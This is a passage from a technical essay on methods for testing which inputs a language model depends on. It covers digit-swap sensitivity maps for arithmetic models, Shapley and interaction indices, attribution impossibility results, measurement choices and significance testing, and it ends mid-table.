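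In experiments like this, some of the variation in a model's choices comes from rewording alone. *Framing Matters* (2026) controls for that by also testing paraphrases that keep the framing and change only the words. Narrating a decision in value-laden terms flipped the models' choices an average of 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and a framing called "temporal slice" flipped them 9 points more often. Making the narrative more vivid had no more effect than paraphrasing. The pattern held in all six model families tested. Without the paraphrases, an experimenter could have mistaken the flips under vivid narration for an effect of vividness.

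He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, looked at which words in a long piece of reasoning respond when the prompt changes. They collected 400 maths solutions written by small Qwen3 models. Keeping the text of each solution fixed, they added a paragraph to the prompt and had the model score every token again. One version of the paragraph said the solution was correct and praised it lavishly, while the other said it was incorrect and criticised it harshly. If the model's probabilities reflected the value of each reasoning step, we would expect the two verdicts to push them in opposite directions.

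Between 8% and 10% of tokens shifted noticeably under both verdicts, and 91.4% to 95.8% of those shifted in the same direction. The large shifts fell mainly on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and operators, which carry the calculation, hardly moved. Three other pairs of prompts, including one that stated the outcome plainly without praise or abuse, led to the same conclusions. He and colleagues interpret the size of a shift as a measure of sensitivity to the added text, not of how much the token contributes to solving the problem.

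This test differs from the multiplication test in two ways. The change is a whole paragraph, and the comparison is with a prompt that has no verdict. Any effect of merely having a verdict in the prompt will therefore appear as agreement between the two conditions. The reported figures also allow the two verdicts to be compared directly, which is closer to a swap. On average, adding a verdict moved the probabilities by 0.034 (the absolute changes summed over the whole vocabulary, per token), and exchanging one verdict for its opposite moved them by 0.028, so the verdict's content had a considerable effect. The probabilities of digits may also have stayed the same because the preceding text had already made the digits nearly certain, which would not make them unimportant.

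He and colleagues then tested their reading by training models. The usual method gives every token in a solution equal credit for the final result. Giving slightly less credit to the sensitive tokens improved scores on all five maths benchmarks for both models they trained, which fits the idea that models have less to learn from those tokens. But giving them slightly more credit also beat the usual method in the one comparison they ran, so these results support that idea only weakly. The evidence about the direction of the shifts is stronger. In another test, they used the sign of the largest shifts to decide whether training should encourage or discourage a token. This reversed the usual signal for as few as 1.5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but".

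## Can a model depend on an input that single swaps do not reveal?

A blank cell doesn't prove that a model ignores an input. Changing the 2 in 12 × 34 to a 7 leaves the units digit, $c_0$, at 8. An experimenter who tried only that swap would conclude that $c_0$ doesn't depend on $a_0$, although $a_0$ is one of only two digits that determine it.

The 7 was an unlucky choice, since with $b_0 = 4$ the other eight replacements all change the units digit. The risk of such a miss depends on $b_0$. If $b_0$ is 0, no replacement changes anything. If it is 5, four of the nine leave the units digit alone, and if it is 2, 4, 6 or 8, one does. If it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, every replacement changes the digit. Over the ten equally likely values of $b_0$, the share of swaps with no effect is

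$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{4}{9} + 4 \times \frac{1}{9}\right) = \frac{17}{90}$$

A model that multiplies perfectly therefore changes the units digit of its answer in 73 of 90 swaps, the same 81% as for the last digit of x × y in the first example. An experimenter who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that the model was flawed. Repeating the test on different problems makes it unlikely that this dependency will be missed, because the chance that five random problems in a row show no change is about 1 in 4,000. Repetition helps much less when changing an input rarely changes the output.

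### Dependencies that seldom matter

The sum 2,495 + 3,504 is 5,999. Changing the last digit of the first number from 5 to 6 makes the sum 6,000, so its thousands digit depends on that units digit. But this happens only because the tens and hundreds columns each add up to 9 and pass the carry along. If the first number were 2,485, the same change would take the sum from 5,989 to 5,990, and the thousands digit would stay at 5.

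Each of the two middle columns adds up to 9 in one problem out of ten. The swap must also create or remove a carry in the units column. Replacing a digit $a$ with $a'$ does that for $|a - a'|$ of the ten possible digits below it, and the average gap between two different digits is 11/3, so the chance is 11/30. Altogether, a swap of the units digit changes the thousands digit with probability

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{11}{30} = \frac{11}{3{,}000}$$

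Bai and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each cell. In that many samples, a perfect adder would be expected to show fewer than four changes and would have a 2.5% chance of showing none. If each change lowered the tracked logit by 5, the cell would average 0.018, compared with 5 for the thousands digit of the same number.

Measuring accuracy doesn't help much either, because a model that ignored the units and assumed no carry whenever both middle columns added up to 9 would get the thousands digit wrong in only 0.45% of problems. It is better to test only sums in which both middle columns add up to 9. On those sums, the perfect adder changes its thousands digit in 37% of swaps, and the faulty model never does. This method requires knowing the task well enough to find the rare cases, which is easy for addition but hard for most of what language models do.

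An analysis of a model's internals can also miss weak dependencies. Bai and colleagues traced how the ICoT model collects the six products of digits that $c_2$ depends on. They found attention to five of them, but could only suggest how the model obtains the sixth, $a_0 b_0$, which they say plays a relatively minor role. One possibility they raise is that the model attends to $a_0$ so slightly that the attention is difficult to see in their plots.

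### Copies of the same fact

Suppose a document states three times that a meeting is on Monday, and a model asked for the day gives whichever day appears most often. Changing any one "Monday" to "Tuesday" leaves two Mondays and one Tuesday, so the answer is still Monday. All three cells are zero, and a larger sample of documents wouldn't change that as long as the three mentions always agree before the swap. The answer changes only when at least two mentions change together.

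The model does depend on each mention in the sense used so far, because if the other two disagreed, the remaining one would decide the answer, but single swaps never create that disagreement. Measuring logits instead of answers reveals the dependence only if the answer's logit is lower when two mentions support it than when all three do.

Leave-one-out tests have the same weakness. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams of language models in which each member has a role and an identical clone. Removing any one member has no measurable effect because its clone still fills the role, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit.

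Partial copies are more common in practice. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task, tested how much the system relies on each kind of information about a candidate model. The model's name and its written description each helped considerably alone but added less when the system already had the other, an overlap that leave-one-out obscured.

### The objection to changing one input at a time

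Engineers object to one-factor-at-a-time analysis partly because it can miss such joint effects. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* makes this objection with geometry, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) repeat it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube with the baseline at its centre, moving one input at a time to its minimum or maximum reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions, but only 1.6% in eight (the number of operand digits in the multiplication task) and 0.25% in ten.

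A sensitivity map averaged over random problems can start from any point, including the corners, so it has no such fixed centre. Saltelli and colleagues accept that this makes a difference, since they class the method of Morris, which samples one-input steps at many locations, as a global method. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) recommends a "radial design", which takes one step per input from each of many random starting points. It describes this as simply one-at-a-time analysis repeated, and says the resulting sample is enough to estimate an input's total effect, which is its influence alone and in combination with other inputs.

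It may seem odd that changing one input could measure its combined effects with others, but the proof is short. Let $X$ be the input under test and $Z$ all the others, and suppose that the inputs vary independently, as the digits of random multiplication problems do. Draw $X$ and a replacement $X'$ from the same distribution and leave $Z$ alone. For any fixed $Z$, the outputs $f(X, Z)$ and $f(X', Z)$ are two independent draws with the same mean and variance. The expected square of their difference is therefore twice that variance. Halving it and averaging over $Z$ gives

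$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X,Z) - f(X',Z)\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid Z)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average variance left in the output when every input except $X$ is fixed. Dividing it by the output's total variance gives the Sobol total-effect index. Since squares can't cancel, the index is zero only if resampling $X$ never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. The left-hand side, computed from a sample, is Jansen's estimator. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, compared eight ways of estimating the index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, and Jansen's was among the most accurate.

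A swap differs slightly from resampling, which picks the same digit again one time in ten if digits are uniformly random. The mean squared change under resampling is therefore nine tenths of the change under swapping. Bai and colleagues' map differs more, because they averaged the logit changes without squaring them, so rises and falls can cancel. But if the changes were squared and the output were fixed, a map of random multiplication problems would measure total effects, and the geometric objection would no longer apply.

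The proof requires independent inputs, and three mentions of the same meeting are far from independent. If the mentions varied independently between Monday and Tuesday, each would have a total effect of one half, but in documents where they always agree, single swaps show no effect.

Total effects also don't show which inputs work together. For example, two models might each take four inputs that are 0 or 1. One counts how many of the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) contain two different values, and the other does the same for (1, 3) and (2, 4). Every input has a total effect of one half in both models, so their maps are identical.

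### Swapping two inputs together

To find out whether inputs $i$ and $j$ work together, the experimenter swaps each alone and then both at once. The second difference combines the four outputs:

$$f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(x^{(j)}) + f(x^{(ij)})$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the original input with $i$ swapped, and $x^{(ij)}$ has both $i$ and $j$ swapped. If the effects of the two inputs are additive, the result is zero.

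In the meeting example, suppose that "Monday" has a logit of 5 when at least two mentions support it and 0 otherwise. Swapping two mentions gives a second difference of 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5, which reveals a dependency that both single swaps missed. A carry can produce the same result. In 13 + 23 = 36, changing either 3 to a 6 gives 39, but changing both gives 42. If the logit of the tens digit 3 falls from 5 to 0 when that digit stops being correct, the second difference is also −5. This value shows that the inputs interact, but not whether they are copies of each other or jointly produce a carry.

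Testing every pair is practical for short inputs. Eight operand digits form 28 pairs, so with one replacement per digit, each problem needs 37 inputs instead of 9. But a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and swapping pairs isn't always enough. If the document mentioned the meeting five times, swapping any two mentions would still leave three that say Monday, so the experimenter would have to swap three at once.

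When the experimenter already knows where the copies are, it's simpler to swap them all together as a single input. Saltelli and colleagues list the ability to treat a group of inputs this way among the desirable properties of a sensitivity analysis. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that scores for separate features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can succeed, though finding the groups is then the hard part.

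### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid choosing a particular group in advance. Call an input present if it has its original token and absent if it has its replacement. Start with every input absent, restore them one by one in random order, and credit each with the change in output that it causes. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With $n$ inputs, where $N$ is the full set and $F(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, that is

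$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\right]$$

In the meeting example, the mention restored second creates the majority, so it is credited with the full 5. Each mention comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1.67. If there were instead two copies, either of which was enough, the first one restored would get all the credit. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) uses this dependence on order to detect redundancy by looking for pairs in which only the first feature added contributes.

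Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose a model gives the answer "same" a logit of 5 if two inputs, each 0 or 1, match, and 0 if they don't. Both inputs start as 1, and their replacements are 0. Once both have been replaced, restoring one lowers the logit by 5 because the inputs now differ, and restoring the other raises it by 5 because they match again. Each input is restored first in half of the orderings, so both Shapley values are zero, even though swapping either input alone changes the answer.

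Interaction indices assign credit to groups of inputs as well. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, compare two that average the second difference over different sets of inputs already present. They use majority voting as a test case, and for three voters it's the same problem as the three mentions. The older Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero. When the third mention is absent, both of the others are needed, and the second difference is 5. When the third is present, either of the others is enough, and it is −5. The index weights these cases equally, so they cancel. The Shapley–Taylor index instead gives more weight to the case where the third is absent:

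$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{F(T \cup \{i,j\}) - F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T \cup \{j\}) + F(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

This gives each pair 1.67, so the three pairs share the whole 5.

| Measure | Three mentions, majority vote | Two inputs, same or different |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit after a single swap | 0 | 5 |
| Second difference from the original input | −5 | 10 |
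| Shapley value of each input | 1.67 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley–Taylor index of each pair | 1.67 | 10 |

*Faith-Shap* (2022) proposes another index, which chooses the scores for inputs and groups that together best approximate the model's output over all subsets. Applied to the three mentions, with groups no larger than pairs, it gives every pair zero and every mention 1.67. The voting rule therefore has no interaction under this index, although another reputable index treats it as all interaction. Because I_{ij} and similar indices only summarise the second differences, experimenters should examine those differences directly where practical.

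Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied their index to trained models. In a network that scores film reviews, the interaction that captures the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in score. In a model that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes, meaning each feature added less when the other was present. The researchers think this is because the features are correlated.

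Exact values require running the model on every subset of inputs. This takes 256 runs for eight digits but about $10^{30}$ for 100 tokens, so researchers sample subsets or use shortcuts. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected the most influential words with integrated gradients and calculated interactions only among those, so they did not measure interactions involving any word that the selection step missed.

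*SPEX* (2025) introduces a method that looks for a small number of important interactions by masking many combinations of inputs. On long inputs, masking the features it ranked highest changed the output more than masking those chosen by any method that scores features separately, which suggests that interactions matter in real language models. In one question-answering example, it picked out the three sentences that people had marked as jointly necessary. But finding interactions of up to five inputs among 100 takes about 20,000 runs, which *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes as too much computation for large models. *ProxySPEX* cuts the number of runs tenfold by relying on the observation that when a group of inputs interacts in a language model, smaller groups within it often do too. A rule that depended only on whether many inputs added up to an odd or even number would break that pattern.

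### An impossibility result for attribution

The zero Shapley values in the same-or-different example reflect a wider problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values), can do no better than random guessing at telling how a model responds to changes in an input.

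The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Completeness makes the scores depend on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the input in question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can keep a model's behaviour fixed near that input and alter it elsewhere to give a feature any score. Two models can therefore have the same score for a feature even though only one responds to it. For any test based only on such scores, the rate of correct detections in the worst case can't exceed the rate of false alarms.

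This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

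The theorem doesn't cover single swaps, because a sensitivity map isn't complete. In the earlier example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the three leave-one-out scores add up to 72 rather than 24. The theorem also doesn't show that Shapley values are always uninformative, since they are exact for linear models. Its formal setting fits digits poorly. The proof assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It also needs baseline values outside the range of changes in question, and there are none when the question is about all ten values of a digit. A Shapley value can still mislead in that case, as the same-or-different example shows.

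Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They estimate that checking whether a model responds to ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs for over 90% sensitivity with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. A swap test is a version of this approach, and for four-digit multiplication it could be exhaustive, because there are only 81 million problems, few enough to run through a two-layer model. Comparing the outputs for every pair of problems that differ in one digit would find every dependency, however rare, because a dependency is by definition a difference in output between two such problems.

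## How far does the result depend on what is swapped and what is measured?

Even in an exhaustive swap test, the experimenter must choose how to calculate the number in each cell of the map. They decide which score to compare, which digit's score to follow, how to treat earlier answer digits, and what to put in place of the original digit. Each choice can change the map even when the model stays the same.

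### Logits, probabilities and differences

Suppose a network is choosing among three tokens, and a swap changes its logits from (4, 1, 0) to (6, 3, 2). All three logits rise by 2, so the probabilities don't change (the first token's stays at 0.936). But Δ for the first token, its original logit minus its swapped one, is 4 − 6 = −2, as if the swap had made that token more likely.

Measuring a raw logit can also miss a real change. If the swap changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 6, 0), the first logit stays at 4 and Δ is zero, although the second token is now the most probable.

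Log-probabilities and logit differences avoid both mistakes. The log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms on the right by the same amount, so the constant cancels. It also cancels in the difference between two logits, $z_i - z_j$, which equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

| Score for the first token | (4, 1, 0) | (6, 3, 2) | (4, 6, 0) |
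|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.119 |
| Log-probability | −0.07 | −0.07 | −2.13 |
| Logit minus the second token's logit | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Log-probability and logit difference both have drawbacks as measures. A log-probability hardly changes once the network is nearly certain. For example, if the logits of three tokens go from (4, 1, 0) to (10, 1, 0), the first token's lead over the second triples, but its log-probability rises by only 0.07. A logit difference needs a second token for comparison, and when the answer is a digit, there are nine others to choose from. Subtracting the average of all ten digit logits is one way to avoid choosing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy internal states from one run of a model into another, recommends checking several scores and trusting the logit difference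 most when they disagree.

Two measures can give very different results for the same model and the same swaps. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. When the experimenters swapped words in the prompt, the effect ratio for the last token of the sentence's subject was 4.33 measured in probability and 1.22 measured in logit difference. That token therefore looks far more important when the effect is measured in probability.

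### The predicted digit, the correct digit or a fixed digit

The experimenter also has to decide which digit's logit to follow. With the relabelled multiplier, following the predicted digit and following the correct digit can produce different cells. If the experimenter follows a fixed digit, such as 7, on every problem, the average change is zero for every network. This is because random swaps replace a 3 with an 8 as often as an 8 with a 3, and the two changes in the logit for 7 are equal and opposite. The experimenter therefore has to average the absolute or squared changes instead.

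The same cancellation affects maps that track the correct digit's logit. If a swap leaves the correct digit unchanged, the experimenter measures the same logit in both directions, and the two changes again add up to zero. A signed average therefore reflects only the swaps that change the correct digit, however the network responds to the others.

Suppose a network should copy $y$ but instead outputs the last digit of $x + y$, with a logit of 5 for that digit and 0 for the rest. Every swap of $x$ changes the output, although $x$ should have no effect.

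| Digit followed when swapping x | Signed average | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 5 | 5 |
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed, such as 7 | 0 | 1 |

A signed map of the correct digit has a blank cell here, which would wrongly suggest that the network ignores $x$. In four-digit multiplication, all twelve cells that should be zero would be blank (apart from sampling noise), even for a model that used those operand digits constantly.

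One advantage of signed averages is that a constant added to every logit on some inputs averages out across swaps in the two directions, so it only adds noise. In a map of absolute or squared changes, the constant would add to the cell's value, so using log-probabilities or logit differences matters more there.

Bai and colleagues give a formula for the signed difference in raw logits and appear to have averaged it unchanged, though they don't state whether they took absolute values first or normalised the results. Readers could check their published code for this, and for which digit they followed when the model was wrong. If they used signed changes in the correct digit's logit, the blank corner of the standard model's map is no evidence that it ignores irrelevant digits. Their main evidence against that model wouldn't be affected, because it comes from cells where swaps do change the correct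 digit.

### Faint cells in an uncertain model

Suppose two networks always choose the right last digit of x × y, but one gives it a logit of 5 and the other a logit of 1, with 0 for every other digit. Exactly the same swaps change both networks' outputs, but the first has a cell of 4.06 and the second a cell of 0.81. On a shared colour scale, the second network would seem to depend on its inputs much less.

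*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which examines how language models answer multiple-choice questions, recommends comparing models by probabilities because their logits often have different scales. Probabilities put both networks on a scale from 0 to 1, but they don't remove the effect of confidence. The average drop in probability is 0.76 for the first network and 0.12 for the second, an even larger ratio than before. Drawing each map on its own scale would make the two look identical, but it would also make a map of tiny, meaningless changes look as strong as any other. Counting the swaps that change the chosen digit is more useful here, and the share is 81% in both networks.

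This matters for the standard model, whose loss stayed high on the middle digits. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 29%, the lower of the earlier estimates of its accuracy on those digits, and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The correct digit's logit is 1.3 above the others. In a second model that gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9%, the lead is 9.1. If swaps moved that lead from one digit to another in both models, the first model's cells would be about seven times fainter than the second's, even though no dependency was missing.

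Uncertainty could therefore explain some of the paleness in the middle of the standard model's map. It is related to missing dependencies, since a model that lacks the information it needs will usually be unsure of the answer. But we can't tell from a cell's colour whether the model ignores a digit or uses it with little confidence. Reporting log-probabilities and the share of changed predictions, and putting both maps on the same scale, would make the comparison easier to interpret.

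### Keeping or regenerating the earlier answer digits

When a model predicts the answer digit $c_k$, its input includes the problem and the earlier answer digits, $c_0$ to $c_{k-1}$. Bai and colleagues' models write 408, the answer to 12 × 34, as 8, 0, 4. Replacing 12 with 17 changes the correct answer to 578, written 8, 7, 5. To test the hundreds digit, the experimenter can keep the original 8 and 0 or let the model produce new digits.

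Keeping the old digits takes less computation, because a transformer given the problem and a complete answer returns the logits for every answer digit in one run. But the model then has to continue "17 × 34 = 8, 0", which no correct calculation would produce. A model might, for example, estimate that the tens column is between 22 and 31 and use the tens digit in its input to find the exact value. Given the correct 7, it would get 27, carry 2 and answer 5 for the hundreds. Given the old 0, it would get 30, carry 3 and answer 6, which matches neither the old hundreds digit nor the new one, even though the model's method works perfectly on ordinary problems.

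Regenerating the digits avoids this mismatch but lets the swap affect the result through them. Suppose the idealised network from the first example had a third output that copied its first, the last digit of x × y. Swapping x would have no effect on the copy if the earlier outputs were kept, but if they were regenerated, the cell would be 4.06, the same as for the product digit.

These cells measure the direct effect and the total effect, respectively. If $P$ is the original problem, $P'$ the swapped one, and $E(P)$ the earlier answer digits that the model produces for $P$, then

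$$\text{direct effect} = f(P, E(P)) - f(P', E(P))$$

$$\text{total effect} = f(P, E(P)) - f(P', E(P'))$$

An indirect effect changes only the earlier digits, from $E(P)$ to $E(P')$, and leaves the problem alone. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total if they don't interact. (This total effect is separate from the Sobol index of the same name, which concerns combinations of inputs.)

The total effect is the natural choice for testing whether a model answers a changed problem correctly from start to finish. The direct effect is better for testing whether the model goes back to the operands for each digit. Bai and colleagues don't state which one they measured. If they kept the old digits, the cancellation described above would also fail in many cells, because swapping back from 17 to 12 would start with the digits for 17 × 34 and wouldn't exactly reverse the first swap.

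Keeping the earlier digits fixed doesn't block every effect that passes through their positions. When the ICoT model predicts $c_2$, its second layer reads from the position of $c_0$, among others. Bai and colleagues found that the first layer stores information there about the products $a_1 b_0$ and $a_0 b_1$. Swapping $a_0$ can change this information even if the token at that position stays the same. The "direct" effect therefore excludes only influence that depends on the values of the earlier digits.

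### Direct effects in written reasoning

The distinction between direct and total effects matters more for models that write long chains of reasoning, because each step becomes input for the next. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates a prompt hint's direct effect on a model's choice among several answers from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was substantial even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. An experimenter who kept the original reasoning and changed only the prompt would miss this indirect effect.

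Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate the direct effects of both the prompt and the earlier reasoning. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the model's output into units, such as sentences or reasoning steps. It removes one unit, leaves the rest of the text as it was, and has the model score each later unit again. The score $S_t$ is the average log-probability per token of output unit $t$. The method then fits a linear model:

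$$S_t \approx \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the experimenter has removed it. The coefficients $\alpha$ measure the influence of prompt units $x_s$ on unit $t$, and the coefficients $\beta$ measure the influence of earlier output units $y_\tau$. For 20 prompt units and 80 output units, the basic version needs 100 runs, one per removal, plus one on the original text if its log-probabilities aren't already available. Letting the model write new reasoning after every removal would take much more computation, and the results would describe all the reasoning the model might have produced instead of one particular text.

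Wei and colleagues applied the method to four open reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt's relative influence was high at the start of the output, fell, and then rose again, usually peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through. The peak came later on harder problems. The researchers suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but say they still need to corroborate this. Their summary uses absolute coefficients, so a prompt sentence that makes a step less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

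A prompt sentence can have a low coefficient even when the reasoning depends on it. Copies of a fact can hide each other's influence, as with the three mentions of Monday. Here the model creates the copies itself, for example when its first reasoning step repeats a train's departure time from the question.

Wei and colleagues tested their rankings by removing the highest-ranked units together, up to 20% of the preceding text, and recording how far the log-probability of the output fell. On a set of school maths problems, DS-Llama-8B scored 231 with AttriCoT's rankings and 196 with the best version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences. For Qwen3-8B the gap was much smaller, 167 to 161. AttriCoT also did better in nearly all the other comparisons, but the test favours it somewhat because both measure log-probabilities of the original text after removals, whereas Thought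 Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of every token the model could have written.

### What to put in place of the original

Replacing a digit with a random one and replacing it with a neighbour, such as a 3 with a 2 or a 4, give different results even in simple arithmetic. When the output is the last digit of x × y, 81% of random swaps of x change it, compared with 90% of neighbouring swaps. A neighbouring swap changes the product by y, which alters the last digit unless y is 0. The pattern reverses for carries. In the four-digit addition example, a random swap of the units digit changes the thousands digit in 11 of 3,000 cases, but a neighbouring swap does so in only 3 of 3,000, since a small change seldom creates or removes a carry. Neither kind of swap is better in general, but maps made with different kinds shouldn't be compared.

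Choosing replacements is harder in language. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace each word with close synonyms supplied by GPT-4. They found that this worked better than using an older tool based on word similarity. One of their test prompts begins "A senior executive is accused of insider trading", and the suggested replacements for "accused" are "alleged", "charged" and "indicted". "Alleged of insider trading" is ungrammatical, and an indictment is a formal step that an accusation isn't. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the bad grammar or the new legal meaning. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reliable replacements are hard to find and may differ in how close they are to the original word.

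Replacing a word with a synonym also tests something different from replacing it with a random word. If the synonym keeps the meaning, a good model's output should change little, so a large change may be a warning sign. But if a random word changes the facts, the task may require a large change. A synonym test could therefore give "accused" a low score even though replacing it with "acquitted" would greatly change the answer.

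Blanks and noise have similar problems. AttriCoT removes whole steps, which can leave reasoning that refers to a result no longer in the text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared swapping words with adding random noise to GPT-2 XL's representation of them. The choice had a large effect on the ratio for the subject's last token under both scores. Measured in probability, the ratio was 4.33 with swapped words and 1.74 with noise. Measured in logit difference, it was 1.22 with swapped words and 0.77 with noise.

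### Is the change larger than chance?

Any change in a network's logits after a swap, however small, is an effect of the swap. But users of commercial models often get only text, and many of these models generate text partly at random. Two answers to the same prompt can differ, so a different answer after a swap may be due to chance.

Rauba and colleagues deal with this by using the model's own variation as a baseline. Their example code collects 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the swapped one. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The method then calculates the energy distance between the two groups:

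$$D = 2\,\overline{d}(Y, Y') - \overline{d}(Y, Y) - \overline{d}(Y', Y')$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an original answer and a swapped-prompt answer. The other two are the average distances within each group. If the answers differ as much within the groups as between them, $D$ is about zero.

To find out how large $D$ could be by chance, the method shuffles all 80 answers, splits them into two new groups of 40 and recalculates $D$, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $D$ is at least as large as it was for the real groups.

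Suppose a model can only recommend treatment A or B, and the distance between two answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If it recommends A in a share $p$ of answers to the original prompt and $q$ of answers to the swapped one, the energy distance is $D = 2(p-q)^2$. If recommendations of A fall from 36 out of 40 to 28 out of 40, $D$ is 0.08 and the p-value over all possible regroupings is about 0.048. So a drop from 90% to 70% is only just significant at the usual 5% level. A smaller change could matter greatly in a hospital and still go undetected with 40 answers per prompt.

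Rauba and colleagues average the p-values over a word's synonyms and over all the places where the word occurs, which makes detection harder still. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.30, which hides the one replacement that clearly changed the answers. The average is also not itself a p-value. When there is no effect, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 about 5% of the time, but the average of three independent p-values would do so only about 0.06% of the time.

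This weakens one of their examples, a description of a patient with suspected heart failure. They conclude that the model is stable because no word had an averaged p-value below 0.05. That result is also compatible with a model that responds strongly to one synonym of an important word. Keeping a separate p-value for each replacement would reveal such cases, but it would require a correction for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 60 tests produce an average of three false alarms even when no replacement has an effect.

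The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Rauba and colleagues ranked words by their effect on each of seven language models and correlated the rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. They attribute the differences to the models and show that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilizes as they collect more answers. But rankings based on weak effects and imperfect synonyms would correlate poorly even between similar models. Repeating the test on one model with new answers and a new set of synonyms would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

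With enough problems, even a trivial average change becomes statistically significant, so significance is the wrong test for a logit map. A better baseline for multiplication is the twelve cells where the operand digit can't affect the correct answer digit. If the map uses absolute changes in log-probability, these cells show how much the model responds to digits that should make no difference. Any other cell whose value is no larger than in those cells is weak evidence of a useful dependency.

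## How can one test whether the output changes in the right way?

A sensitivity map shows how much an output changed, but not whether it changed correctly. In an expected-change test, the experimenter swaps one input, computes what the output should now be, and scores the model against that value. For multiplication, the correct output is easy to find by recalculating the product.

### Three scores for one swap

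Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the correct rule, $x$ the original input and $x^{(i)}$ the input after a swap of token $i$. Each swap then gives three yes-or-no scores:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| The output changed | $f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)})$ |
| It changed exactly when it should | $f$ and $g$ both change, or neither does |
| It took the right value | $f(x^{(i)}) = g(x^{(i)})$ |

Take the model that leaves out the carry when it works out the tens digit. For 12 × 34 it adds 2 × 3 and 1 × 4, gets 10 and answers 0. This is correct, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves nothing to carry. Here is one swap of each digit:

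| Swap | New problem | Correct tens digit | Model's tens digit | Changed exactly when it should | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$: 2 to 7 | 17 × 34 = 578 | 7 | 5 | yes | no |
| $a_1$: 1 to 6 | 62 × 34 = 2,108 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| $b_0$: 4 to 9 | 12 × 39 = 468 | 6 | 5 | yes | no |
| $b_1$: 3 to 5 | 12 × 54 = 648 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |

The model's digit changes on three of the four swaps, the same three on which the correct digit changes. However, it has the right value on only two of the four. Both errors come from swapping a units digit, which creates a carry that the model does not account for.

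Over all random problems, the scores are:

| Digit swapped | Changed | Changed exactly when it should | Right value | Right value, if the original answer was right |
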